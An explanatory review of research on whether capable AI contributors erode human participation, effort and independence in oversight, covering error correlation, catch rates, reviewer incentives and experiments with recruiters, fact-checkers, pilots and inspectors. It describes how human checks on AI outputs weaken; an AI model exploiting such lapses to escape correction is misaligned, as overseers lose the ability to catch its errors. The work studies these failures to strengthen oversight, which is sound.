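# Do capable AI participants crowd out independent human judgment in collective oversight?

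## What would it mean for AI to crowd out human judgment?

In collective oversight, several participants check an output or decision, and a vote, an average or an editor combines their judgments. Examples include peer review of scientific papers, code review, forecasting tournaments and the crowd-written corrections that some social media sites attach to posts. AI systems now contribute to such groups as advisers to the human participants or as participants themselves. An AI contributor crowds out human judgment when its presence causes human participation, effort or independence to fall.

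Suppose a company is about to publish a safety report on one of its products. A lawyer, an engineer and a statistician each read the 40-page draft and list the errors they find, and an editor fixes every error listed. The company then adds an AI system that reads the same draft and posts its list before the people start. The lawyer might now drop out because the AI's list already looks thorough, which is a loss of participation. The engineer might stay but read only ten pages closely instead of 40, which is a loss of effort. The statistician might read all 40 pages as carefully as ever but, with the AI's list at hand, concentrate on the tables it flagged and miss an error in one it didn't. This is a loss of independence, which is the degree to which one participant's errors don't help predict another's.

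Some of these changes are easier to see from outside than others. A list of reviewers shows that the lawyer has gone, and a log of reading times might show the skimming. The statistician's hours and signature look the same, so only a comparison of errors would reveal the change.

### The terms researchers use

Psychologists and human-factors researchers have studied parts of this problem under separate names, most of them older than current AI. Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than one would alone, whether the others on the task are people or machines. Automation complacency means putting less effort into monitoring a machine that is usually right. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention.

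Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. It reduces independence because the person repeats the machine's error. The statistician who passed over the unflagged table is an example of this bias, which can affect even careful readers.

Two further terms describe how the source of advice affects the weight people give it. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight because an algorithm produced it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on identical advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. This tendency pulls human judgments towards the machine's and so lowers independence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give advice less weight because an algorithm produced it, often after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst,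 Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after watching both make the same mistake. Aversion keeps people's judgments separate from the AI's, but it also leads them to discard good advice.

Accepting wrong AI advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct AI advice is called under-reliance. None of these terms describes the lawyer's case. People paid to sit through a laboratory session rarely leave, so evidence about participation has to come mostly from working systems that people are free to quit.

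### Why a group's errors have to differ

Suppose three reviewers each judge a claim true or false, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. All three are right on 51.2% of claims and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always erred on the same claims, the majority would be right 80% of the time, no better than a single reviewer. This example illustrates the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) states that the accuracy of a panel of AI judges climbs towards certainty as the panel grows, provided that each judge does better than chance and votes independently. Averaging numerical estimates works similarly. One person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but an error that everyone shares stays in the average however many people join.

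People's judgments are rarely fully independent, even when they never speak to each other. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that this is usually because people rely on similar information and process it in similar ways. Social influence adds to the overlap.

How much does the overlap cost? Take n judges who are equally good, and let r be the average error correlation between pairs of them, a number from −1 to 1 for how far two judges err on the same cases in the same direction. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of all n judgments has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m fully independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent judges:

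n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When the correlation r is zero, 25 judges count as 25 independent judges. When r is 0.2 they count as 25/5.8, or about 4.3, and when r is 0.77 they count as 25/19.48, or about 1.3. Recruiting more of the same kind hardly helps, because when r is positive the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 for r = 0.2 and 1.3 for r = 0.77. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) made the general point in decision analysis, showing that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

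Both values are realistic. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and reports 0.77 among three AI models. But these correlations vary with the task and with how error is measured. The ten AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had an average correlation of only 0.206, which still made them equivalent to just 3.5 independent judges. The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, but this seems to matter little in practice. For nine AI judges, Kohli got 2.18 effective judges with the formula and 2.16 with a method that does not need the assumption.

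A large group with a high r is wasteful, and it can also look more reliable than it is. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates a judge's lasting biases from the chance variation between one judgment and the next. Twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 evaluators would, but averaging their scores cuts chance variation to 0.29 of one evaluator's. The panel's scores are therefore steadier than a single member's but almost as biased.

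An AI adviser can raise r, the correlation between people's errors, without anyone in the group talking to anyone else. Suppose 25 people estimate some quantity with unrelated errors, and an AI's estimate is about as good as any one person's. If everyone moves halfway towards the AI's estimate, the variance of each person's error falls by half, but the group's average gets worse. All 25 answers now contain half of the AI's error, so r rises from 0 to 0.5, and the error variance of the group's average rises from 0.04 to 0.26 times one person's original error variance. For the group to gain from this advice, the AI would have to be more accurate than the average of about eight such people. A strong system may well be that accurate on many tasks, so the arithmetic does not show that AI advice harms groups in general, only that a test of individuals can give the wrong answer about the group.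 In their review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) also suggest that several AI-assisted contributions may bring less diversity than their number suggests.

### Accuracy and the catch rate

Oversight of an AI system is meant to find the AI's errors, which is a narrower purpose than getting most answers right. The catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the human check detects, measures how well oversight does this. It can fall even while overall accuracy, the share of all cases that come out right, rises.

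Suppose people check 1,000 claims, of which the AI judges 900 correctly. The numbers below are invented to show the mechanism.

| Claims judged correctly by | AI right (900 claims) | AI wrong (100 claims) | All 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the AI | 720 (80%) | 70 (70%) | 790 (79%) |
| People who see the AI's verdict | 860 (96%) | 40 (40%) | 900 (90%) |

Accuracy has gone up by 11 points. People working alone would have correctly judged 70 of the 100 claims the AI gets wrong, but with its help they correctly judge 40. The assisted group is exactly as accurate as the AI alone, because people correct 40 of the AI's errors but get wrong 40 other claims that it judged correctly.

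Whether overall accuracy rises depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right 90% of the time, a gain of one percentage point on the cases it gets right offsets a loss of nine points on the cases it gets wrong. If it is right 99% of the time, the same gain offsets a loss of 99 points, so the human check could almost disappear without lowering overall accuracy. Overall accuracy therefore becomes a poorer guide to how well the human check works as the AI gets better.

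The pattern also appears in real data, in a milder form. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. Each dataset included people who worked without the AI. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. Their estimates imply that people with AI advice did about 5.5 points better than unaided people when the AI was right and about 5.3 points worse when it was wrong, for a net gain of roughly three points once weighted by how often each happened. The loss when the AI was wrong is fairly small, and it includes some cases where the AI was unsure rather than confidently mistaken, because Berger and colleagues followed the original study of news headlines in scoring unsure advice as wrong.

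The catch rate can also fall when reviewers are as accurate as ever, if their errors coincide more often with the AI's. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) defines error correlation, r, as the correlation between whether the human is wrong and whether the AI is wrong on each case. Its expression for how often both err implies that, when a human and an AI give yes-or-no verdicts with equal accuracy a, the human catches a fraction a(1 − r) of the AI's errors. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time therefore catches 80% of the AI's errors if the two sets of errors are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.5 the same reviewer catches 40%, and at 0.77 about 18%, although an accuracy test would still give 80% in each case.

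### What would count as evidence

Testing for crowding out requires comparing people's judgments made with the AI to judgments of the same cases made without it, either by the same people or by others assigned at random. A low catch rate alone is not enough, because the AI's remaining errors may be subtle ones that people would have missed anyway. One of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used comes close to providing this comparison. Twenty-one endoscopists diagnosed 504 lesions from video clips without diagnostic advice, then diagnosed the same lesions with it at least two weeks later. However, the unaided session always came first, so practice might have improved their performance in the second.

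In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question. Those without an AI declined at a rate of 0.36 in one study and 0.44 in its replication, while those who could consult an AI almost never did. Without the comparison group, a researcher would have seen only that people with AI access almost always answered, and might have concluded that they knew the answers. A withheld verdict is useful in oversight because the editor can see from it that nobody has settled the point.

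Besides using a comparison group, researchers need to measure performance in the cases where the AI errs, not just average performance. To identify those cases, someone must either plant errors or establish the truth afterwards. This is harder with accurate systems. An AI that is right 99% of the time makes about ten errors in 1,000 cases, and if the number that people catch drops from seven to four, the difference could easily be chance.

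Finding the cause of a drop requires other measures. Participation counts should include the people who leave, because the average quality of the remaining reviewers rises if the weakest ones quit. Reading time or the number of sources opened is a rough measure of effort. Independence should be measured by the correlation of errors. Agreement is a poor substitute, since people also agree more when an AI has helped them reach the right answer. Errors can also be correlated because some cases are hard for everyone. To account for this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among cases of similar difficulty. The correlation after shuffling was 0.06, compared with the observed 0.39, so difficulty, at least as Kohli measured it, could not explain most of the overlap.

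Even when people clearly put in less effort and catch fewer errors, this may be a choice that those involved would defend. The engineer, for example, has stopped checking the calculations because the AI does them better. If the engineer uses the saved hours to check whether the product was tested under the right conditions, the company has a division of labour, usually called delegation. If the engineer checks nothing else instead, the review is weaker. In either case, the engineer would miss an error planted in the calculations, so the catch rate for such errors can't distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires knowing what the engineer checked instead, whether that work found anything, and whether the editor still counts the engineer's signature as a second check on the calculations.

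## Do people check less as the AI gets better?

Checking takes time, and the better an AI gets, the less often that time turns up an error. A reviewer who weighs only personal costs and benefits will check an output when

error rate × chance of catching an error × personal cost of a miss > cost of a check

Suppose a check takes a dollar's worth of the reviewer's time and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs the reviewer 50 dollars, say in lost bonus. If the AI gets 10% of outputs wrong, a check saves the reviewer 0.10 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 dollars on average, so the reviewer checks everything. Once the error rate falls below 2.5%, checking costs the reviewer more than it saves.

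Over 1,000 outputs, the AI with a 10% error rate makes 100 errors. The reviewer catches 80 and misses 20. The company then switches to an AI with a 2.4% error rate, which makes only 24 errors, but the reviewer no longer checks, so all 24 get through. The catch rate has fallen from 80% to zero, and the company ends up with four more errors than before.

This reversal depends on fairly specific numbers. If the new AI's error rate were below 2%, it would let through fewer errors than the old arrangement even if nobody checked it. The loss is bigger at the threshold where people stop checking. An AI that errs on 2.6% of outputs still gets checked, and only about five errors per 1,000 outputs get through. An unchecked AI would need an error rate of about 0.5% to do as well.

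Stopping makes sense for the reviewer, but not necessarily for the company. If each error costs the company 1,000 dollars, it would want every output checked until the error rate fell to 0.125%. It could keep the reviewer checking by making each missed error cost the reviewer more. At an error rate of 1%, a miss would have to cost the reviewer 125 dollars to make checking worthwhile, and at 0.1% it would have to cost 1,250 dollars.

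### What it costs to keep people checking

A company can rarely fine a reviewer 125 dollars for a missed error. To create the same incentive with bonuses alone, it has to pay the reviewer 125 dollars for every correct output, even though the AI got nearly all of them right by itself. At a 1% error rate, the company pays almost 125,000 dollars per 1,000 outputs to catch eight errors.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School (2025) named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version. In their model the AI errs with probability p, and a reviewer who puts in effort e corrects an error with probability q(e), so the final output is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). Effort costs the reviewer c(e). If the employer pays R for each correct output, a little more effort raises the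 reviewer's expected pay at the rate R·p·q′(e) and raises the cost at the rate c′(e). The reviewer stops where the two are equal, which gives

R = c′(e) / (p · q′(e))

To hold effort at any fixed level, the pay has to grow in proportion to 1/p.

Yin and colleagues showed that no payment scheme can avoid this if pay depends only on which final outputs are right. Such schemes include spot checks on a random sample, bonuses for reaching an accuracy target and payment for agreeing with other reviewers. Under all of these, the pay needed rises without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. The proven minimum may rise slowly, though. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while 1/p grows a hundredfold.

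The result also depends on paying for correct outputs rather than for corrections. In the example, a bounty of $125 for each confirmed correction would cost about $1,000 per 1,000 outputs, the same as the reviewer's time. Confirming the corrections would cost extra.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational employer may delay adopting a better AI, prefer a less reliable one, or drop human oversight and accept occasional failures. They also recommend AI systems whose weak spots people can predict. To see why, suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs. If the errors are scattered at random, a reviewer with the original 50-dollar stake would check nothing. But if eight of them fall among 100 outputs of an unfamiliar type, a reviewer who recognises that type faces an 8% error rate there. Checking those 100 is then worthwhile even at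 the same stake, and catches 6.4 of the ten errors on average.

Authority, like money, can motivate people. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans (2020) modelled whether a firm should give the final say to a person or an AI. As Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) explains, people gather more information when the decision is theirs, so a firm may do better to leave it with them even if the AI would decide better. If the AI has the final say but is imperfect, the firm may want one that errs often enough to keep its staff alert. In some cases, the firm may even prefer an AI whose proposals the staff dislike. Managers who prefer to hire people like themselves might read every application closely if an unbiased AI kept ranking other candidates higher, because they would need grounds to overrule it. They would put in more effort, but the firm's hiring decisions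 would still be made by biased managers.

An employer may also decide that careful work is no longer worth paying for. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only a little easier. In an example with invented numbers, careful work always succeeds, passable work succeeds 80% of the time, and the employer sees only the result. Before AI, careful work takes effort the worker values at 6 dollars, and passable work takes effort valued at 4. To make careful work worthwhile for the worker, the employer has to pay (6 − 4)/0.2 = 10 dollars for each success. AI lowers the two values to 5 and 1 dollars. The necessary payment then doubles to (5 − 1)/0.2 = 20 dollars, even though careful work has become easier, because doing passable work instead now saves the worker 4 dollars of effort rather than 2.

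If a success is worth 40 dollars, the employer used to earn 30 from careful work. With AI, it would earn 20 from careful work but 31 from passable work at a flat wage of one dollar, assuming the worker has no better offer. The employer therefore stops asking for care, and the success rate drops to 80%. The total value of the job, after subtracting the worker's effort, falls from 34 dollars to 31. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar effect in a model of investment, where a better AI raises the chance that a project succeeds even when the worker shirks.

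In these job-design models, checking can decline even if AI errors remain common, and the employer, not the reviewer, makes that choice. The key assumption is about how much effort work takes, and Fahn and colleagues support it with evidence from tasks such as writing and customer support. That evidence doesn't address whether AI also makes passable checking easier than careful checking.

### Free-riding on what others find out

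A reviewer in a group can rely on colleagues as well as on the AI. In this example, several reviewers are assigned to each output from the AI with the 10% error rate. An editor fixes any error a reviewer finds, and each reviewer loses 50 dollars if an error gets past all of them. If the first reviewer checks everything, a second check helps only with the 20% of errors that the first one misses, and it catches 80% of those. The second check is worth 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.80 dollars to the reviewer who does it, less than the dollar it costs.

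If nobody has the job of going first, each reviewer will check some of the time. The rate is stable when a reviewer does equally well by checking or skipping. With two reviewers, an error then gets past both about 6% of the time, and with three it gets past all of them 12.5% of the time. With ten, each reviewer checks only about 18% of the outputs, and an error gets past all of them 21% of the time, slightly worse than the 20% for one reviewer working alone.

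Economists have studied this problem in juries and committees. Kaushik Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, showed that a larger jury can reach worse verdicts because each juror has less reason to pay attention. Nicola Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, examined how a committee's size and voting rule affect its members' willingness to gather information. In a majority vote, a member's research changes the outcome only if the other votes are evenly split. An AI whose verdict everyone sees can prevent such a split. If two of three reviewers adopt the AI's verdict, the third can't change the outcome and has no reason to check.

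Free-riding can also degrade the information that free-riders depend on. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988 with a model of learning, which Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky rebuilt and extended in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025). They simulate 1,000 individuals in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. An individual can investigate the world, which carries a penalty and has a 63% chance of finding the best behaviour, or copy someone else without penalty. Individuals with the best behaviour survive 93% of the time, compared with 85% for the others, and newcomers inherit their way of learning from the survivors.

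At first, copying works better than investigating, so copiers multiply. But copiers don't notice when the world changes. As fewer individuals investigate, more of what copiers learn is out of date, until copying does no better than investigating. In the long run about 58% of the population has the right behaviour, the same share as when nobody could copy, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

Collins and colleagues then added an AI that anyone can consult for free and that learns by matching the average of the whole population. The long-run share stayed at 58%, even when they made copying other people harder or less reliable than copying the AI. The population ends up no better or worse informed than it would be without AI, because the fall in first-hand investigation cancels out the benefit of easy answers.

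The simulation's result depends on the AI knowing only what people have already found out, so it would not hold for an AI that can gather new information by testing claims against the world. In oversight, the closest match to the simulated AI would be a moderation system trained on the decisions of the same moderators who now consult it.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to screen 44 CVs each for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the CVs from an OECD survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about 40 dollars on average, plus up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

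Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three AIs, which were right on about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of CVs. Recruiters with an AI were told what accuracy to expect. Everyone judged 12 practice CVs, with feedback after each, and then 32 more without feedback. The table covers those 32 CVs for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Each figure for an AI group is the no-AI average plus the estimated effect of that AI.

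| | No AI | AI right 75% | AI right 85% | AI right over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per CV | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per CV | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each CV than those with the 85% AI, a difference too large to put down to chance. Nearly all of it arose because the weaker AI made recruiters suspicious, which slowed them down. Those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they clicked to open further parts of a CV. The paper's title therefore overstates how much the better AI reduced recruiters' effort.

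The effect on decisions was even weaker. The two groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Users of the weaker AI did better only on the score that took confidence into account, and that result was borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls). Dell'Acqua preregistered both measures.

Others have described these results more strongly. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, calls them "clear and striking". In *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the good AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. They did about two points better, though that difference could also be due to chance.

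Jason Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. The better one was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may have caused part of the effect. He doubts the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result for time. His main objection is that recruiters with the 85% AI could have been right 85% of the time by accepting everything it recommended, but they overruled it often enough to be right only 74% of the time.

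The paper does not give a catch rate, but one can be calculated from how often recruiters followed the AI and how often they were right. By that calculation, they overruled the 85% AI on about half of its errors and the 75% AI on about 95%. The 95% figure is hard to believe, so the difference is weaker support for the theory than it appears. Recruiters with the 75% AI agreed with it on only 53% of CVs. People as accurate as the no-AI group would have agreed with it on about 61% without seeing its advice, if their errors were unrelated to the AI's. The published measure of following may therefore capture something other than simple agreement.

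Dell'Acqua's model helps explain why the decisions differed so little. In the model, a recruiter who sees the AI's signal makes an effort only if they are still unsure enough to justify it, and effort always produces the right answer. Decisions are therefore perfect when the AI is either perfect or useless, because a recruiter with a useless AI always makes the effort, and they are worse with any AI in between. The real recruiters were right 72% of the time without AI, so extra effort could help far less than the model assumes.

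### Fact-checkers and a confident AI

An AI can also be more confident in some answers than in others, and people might save their effort for the doubtful ones. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with 1,501 Americans, who each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. Each statement was shown with a probability that it was true, which the researchers had taken from GPT-4o and adjusted to match how often such statements were true. GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment began in July 2024. Participants could look things up. They earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning another 20 dollars.

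The researchers measured effort by time spent, clicks on a Google link and whether participants said they had used an outside source. People spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain that a statement was true than when it gave even odds, and they also clicked the link less and reported using outside sources less often. Some of that gap may exist because the statements the AI was sure about seem to have been slightly easier for people too.

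A second stage avoids this problem. Two thousand other people each judged 40 statements under varying conditions, including some statements for which they did not see the AI's estimate. Showing the estimate had these effects:

| | Estimate hidden | Estimate shown |
|---|---|---|
| Time per statement | 48.3 seconds | 44.6 seconds |
| Used an outside source | 69% | 63% |
| Clicked the Google link | 42% | 37% |
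| Correct verdicts | 68.9% | 72.3% |

Effort fell by roughly a tenth, mostly when the AI was confident. The drop was seven seconds when the AI put the chance of truth above 75%, and one second when its estimate was between 25% and 75%.

So people checked less when the AI sounded confident, but they lost little accuracy as a result. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants would have been right using only their own research. Seeing the AI's estimate lowered that figure by 0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, but it fell by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated as probably false. These estimates depend on a statistical model of how people combine their own research with the AI's advice, and the researchers did not preregister that part of the analysis.

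Like the recruiters, participants gave the AI too little weight. When it put the chance that a statement was true above about 69% or below about 33%, they would have done better to adopt its verdict. They underweighted it mainly because they were overconfident in their own research. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true.

These accuracy figures do not show what share of the AI's errors people catch. People who focus their checking on doubtful statements are most likely to miss the errors that the AI states confidently.

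In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their results would change with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged 86.4% of statements correctly with web access, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o in the experiment. They assumed, without running new tests on people, that people would respond to a given probability as participants had in 2024. The best division of labour would then send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, and their help would add 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, down from 2.3. If people saw the AI's estimate and made every decision themselves, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the AI's alone.

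That assumption leaves out the effect of knowing that the newer system is usually right. Someone who knows this may spend less time on a statement it rates at 90% than participants spent when GPT-4o gave the same rating.

### Where the model and the evidence part

Neither experiment found the cutoff that the simple model predicts, with people checking everything above some error rate and nothing below it. When the AI was certain, the fact-checkers still spent about 60% as long as when it was completely uncertain. For a statement that the AI rated 95% likely to be true, even a perfect check would have raised the expected bonus by less than two cents, excluding the 20-dollar lottery. Recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time still spent 19 seconds on each CV and rejected its advice on 15% of them.

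People may keep checking for several reasons. The recruiters were paid by the hour, so skipping a check gained them little. Some people may enjoy the task or feel that they owe some work for their pay, and overconfident people will overestimate what a check can add. Sessions also lasted only an hour or so, while a habit of skipping checks could take weeks to form in a job where the AI is almost always right.

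Reviewers at work usually don't know the error rate either, whereas participants in both experiments were told how far to trust the AI. An AI with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of getting 100 outputs in a row right. A reviewer who goes by experience could easily conclude that the AI never errs and stop checking well before stopping makes sense under the model.

The larger gap is in the range of error rates tested. The model's most worrying predictions concern systems that err on a few percent of outputs or fewer, but the imperfect AIs in these experiments were wrong on 15% to 27% of cases, often enough that checking could still be worthwhile. The only system with rare errors was the recruiters' near-perfect AI, which reported the right answers and so gave them nothing to catch. The experiments therefore support the claim that people adjust their effort to how reliable an AI seems, but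 they don't show how many errors people would miss if an AI were wrong 1% of the time.

Both studies also measured how much effort people chose to make, but a reviewer who is trying hard can still lose attention when errors are rare. Participants worked alone, so neither study tested free-riding, where each reviewer in a group can hope that someone else has done the checking.

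## Do people slacken when others, human or machine, share the checking?

Research on how sharing a task affects effort began with the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann, who had men pull a rope alone and in groups. He reported in 1913 that the pull per man fell as the group grew. But the men may have tried just as hard in groups and lost some force by pulling at slightly different moments.

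In 1979, Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated reduced effort from poor coordination and named the loss of effort social loafing. They asked students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. Some students shouted alone but believed that others were shouting with them, so poor coordination could not affect the result. Those who thought one other person was shouting made 82% as much noise as they did when they knew they were alone, and those who thought five others were shouting made 74% as much.

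People also loaf on tasks that need attention rather than strength. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies of loafing and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. If effort follows a bell curve, the typical group member works less hard than about two-thirds of people working alone. The effect was smaller when others could identify and judge each person's contribution, when the task was meaningful to the participants, and when they believed the result depended on their own contribution. Cymek notes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) that loafing gets worse when a co-worker performs well and when group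 members duplicate each other's work. A reviewer who checks outputs after a reliable AI has checked them faces both conditions.

### Two people watching one machine

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person also protects a crew against automation bias. According to the report to NASA, 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map never did.

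On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people flying alone on either count. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling participants that they must verify. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but not the number of unannounced events they missed.

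The second person in this experiment was a fairly weak check, because only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve while watching the instruments. The researchers also did not record how often each person looked at the gauges, so the pairs may have loafed, or both members may have relied on the same aid and missed the same events.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey counted how often people checked an automated system's diagnoses. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They did two other jobs while the system made 144 diagnoses, each of which they could verify by clicking on two readings. Some participants were solely responsible for checking the diagnoses. Others believed that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint result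 counted.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| Both partners combined | 125 |

The combined figure counts a diagnosis if either partner checked it. Two people who each checked as much as the solo participants, without coordinating, would have covered about 137 diagnoses. Loafing therefore removed roughly half of what a second person should have added. The pairs covered 13 more diagnoses than people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18), and the paper concludes that loafing can completely cancel the benefit of a second person. But with 36 participants, the experiment was too small to reliably distinguish a halved benefit from no benefit. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more, while people with a partner checked slightly less.

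The plant's automation never failed in that study, so there were no errors to catch. Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer of them than people working alone, and two partners together found no more than one person working alone. But pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment found more failures than individuals did, because each partner monitored about as well as someone working alone. This fits the meta-analysis, in which people loafed less when others could see their individual contributions.

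### When one person checks after another

Reviewers often work in sequence rather than side by side, and the second may or may not see what the first found. Cymek compared the two arrangements in 2024, using noisy images that resembled mammograms. Participants had to find the letter E and ignore the letter F.

In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. Neither inspector spent less time or searched a smaller area than people working alone. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two people working independently.

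In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner. Cymek had scripted the marks to be always right for three-quarters of the session and then stop, although nine targets remained. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, solo inspectors spent 7.6, and first inspectors spent 8.9. About two-thirds of the gap between first and second inspectors therefore arose because first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their marks, took longer than people working alone, rather than because second inspectors loafed. The difference between first and solo inspectors narrowly missed statistical significance. Once the marks stopped, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine targets and solo inspectors found 3.21, which is no reliable difference.

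A partner who suddenly stops marking anything is easier to notice than one who occasionally misses a target. In the last quarter, second inspectors searched slightly more of each image, if anything, while the others searched less.

Cymek also describes earlier experiments with Dietrich Manzey (2022) in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner checked much less and missed more defects than people working alone, while those who did not see their partner's verdicts kept up their effort. In a separate study of document checking, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also spent less time on each CV when they had the better AI.

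People therefore seem most likely to slacken when they can see that a partner is reliable and other work competes for their attention. Even then, the pairs in the chemical experiments found more defects than individuals did, although sharing the work made each second checker less useful.

### A robot that marks the defects first

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the human partner with a robot. Their results come from 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and participants had to move a small square over them with the mouse to bring any part into focus, so the researchers could record how much of each board people uncovered and how long they took.

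Every participant first watched an industrial robot arm called Panda hold a webcam over a tray of boards. About half then worked alone on boards they believed were different from the robot's. The others received boards that the robot had supposedly inspected already, with red squares around the defects. They had to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. They worked behind a partition, where they could hear the robot moving, and saw its photograph on their screens. The robot actually inspected nothing, and the researchers had prepared the marks in advance.

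The images came in four blocks of 80, each with 24 defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the fourth. People working alone found 4.23 of these five on average (85%), while people working with the robot found 3.30 (66%). Those working with the robot therefore missed about twice as many of the five.

A manager would have seen little sign of this by watching the participants work or asking them about it. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image and sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to about 11 in the last two. Afterwards, both groups agreed to a similar degree that they had put a lot of effort into the search, had done a very good job and had felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that participants kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it uncovered.

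The statistical comparison of area and time leaves out the fourth block, the only one in which the two groups could be compared on unmarked defects. In the earlier blocks, the robot had marked every defect. Its partners may have begun to look less carefully within minutes or only after about an hour of faultless marks, and the experiment cannot show which.

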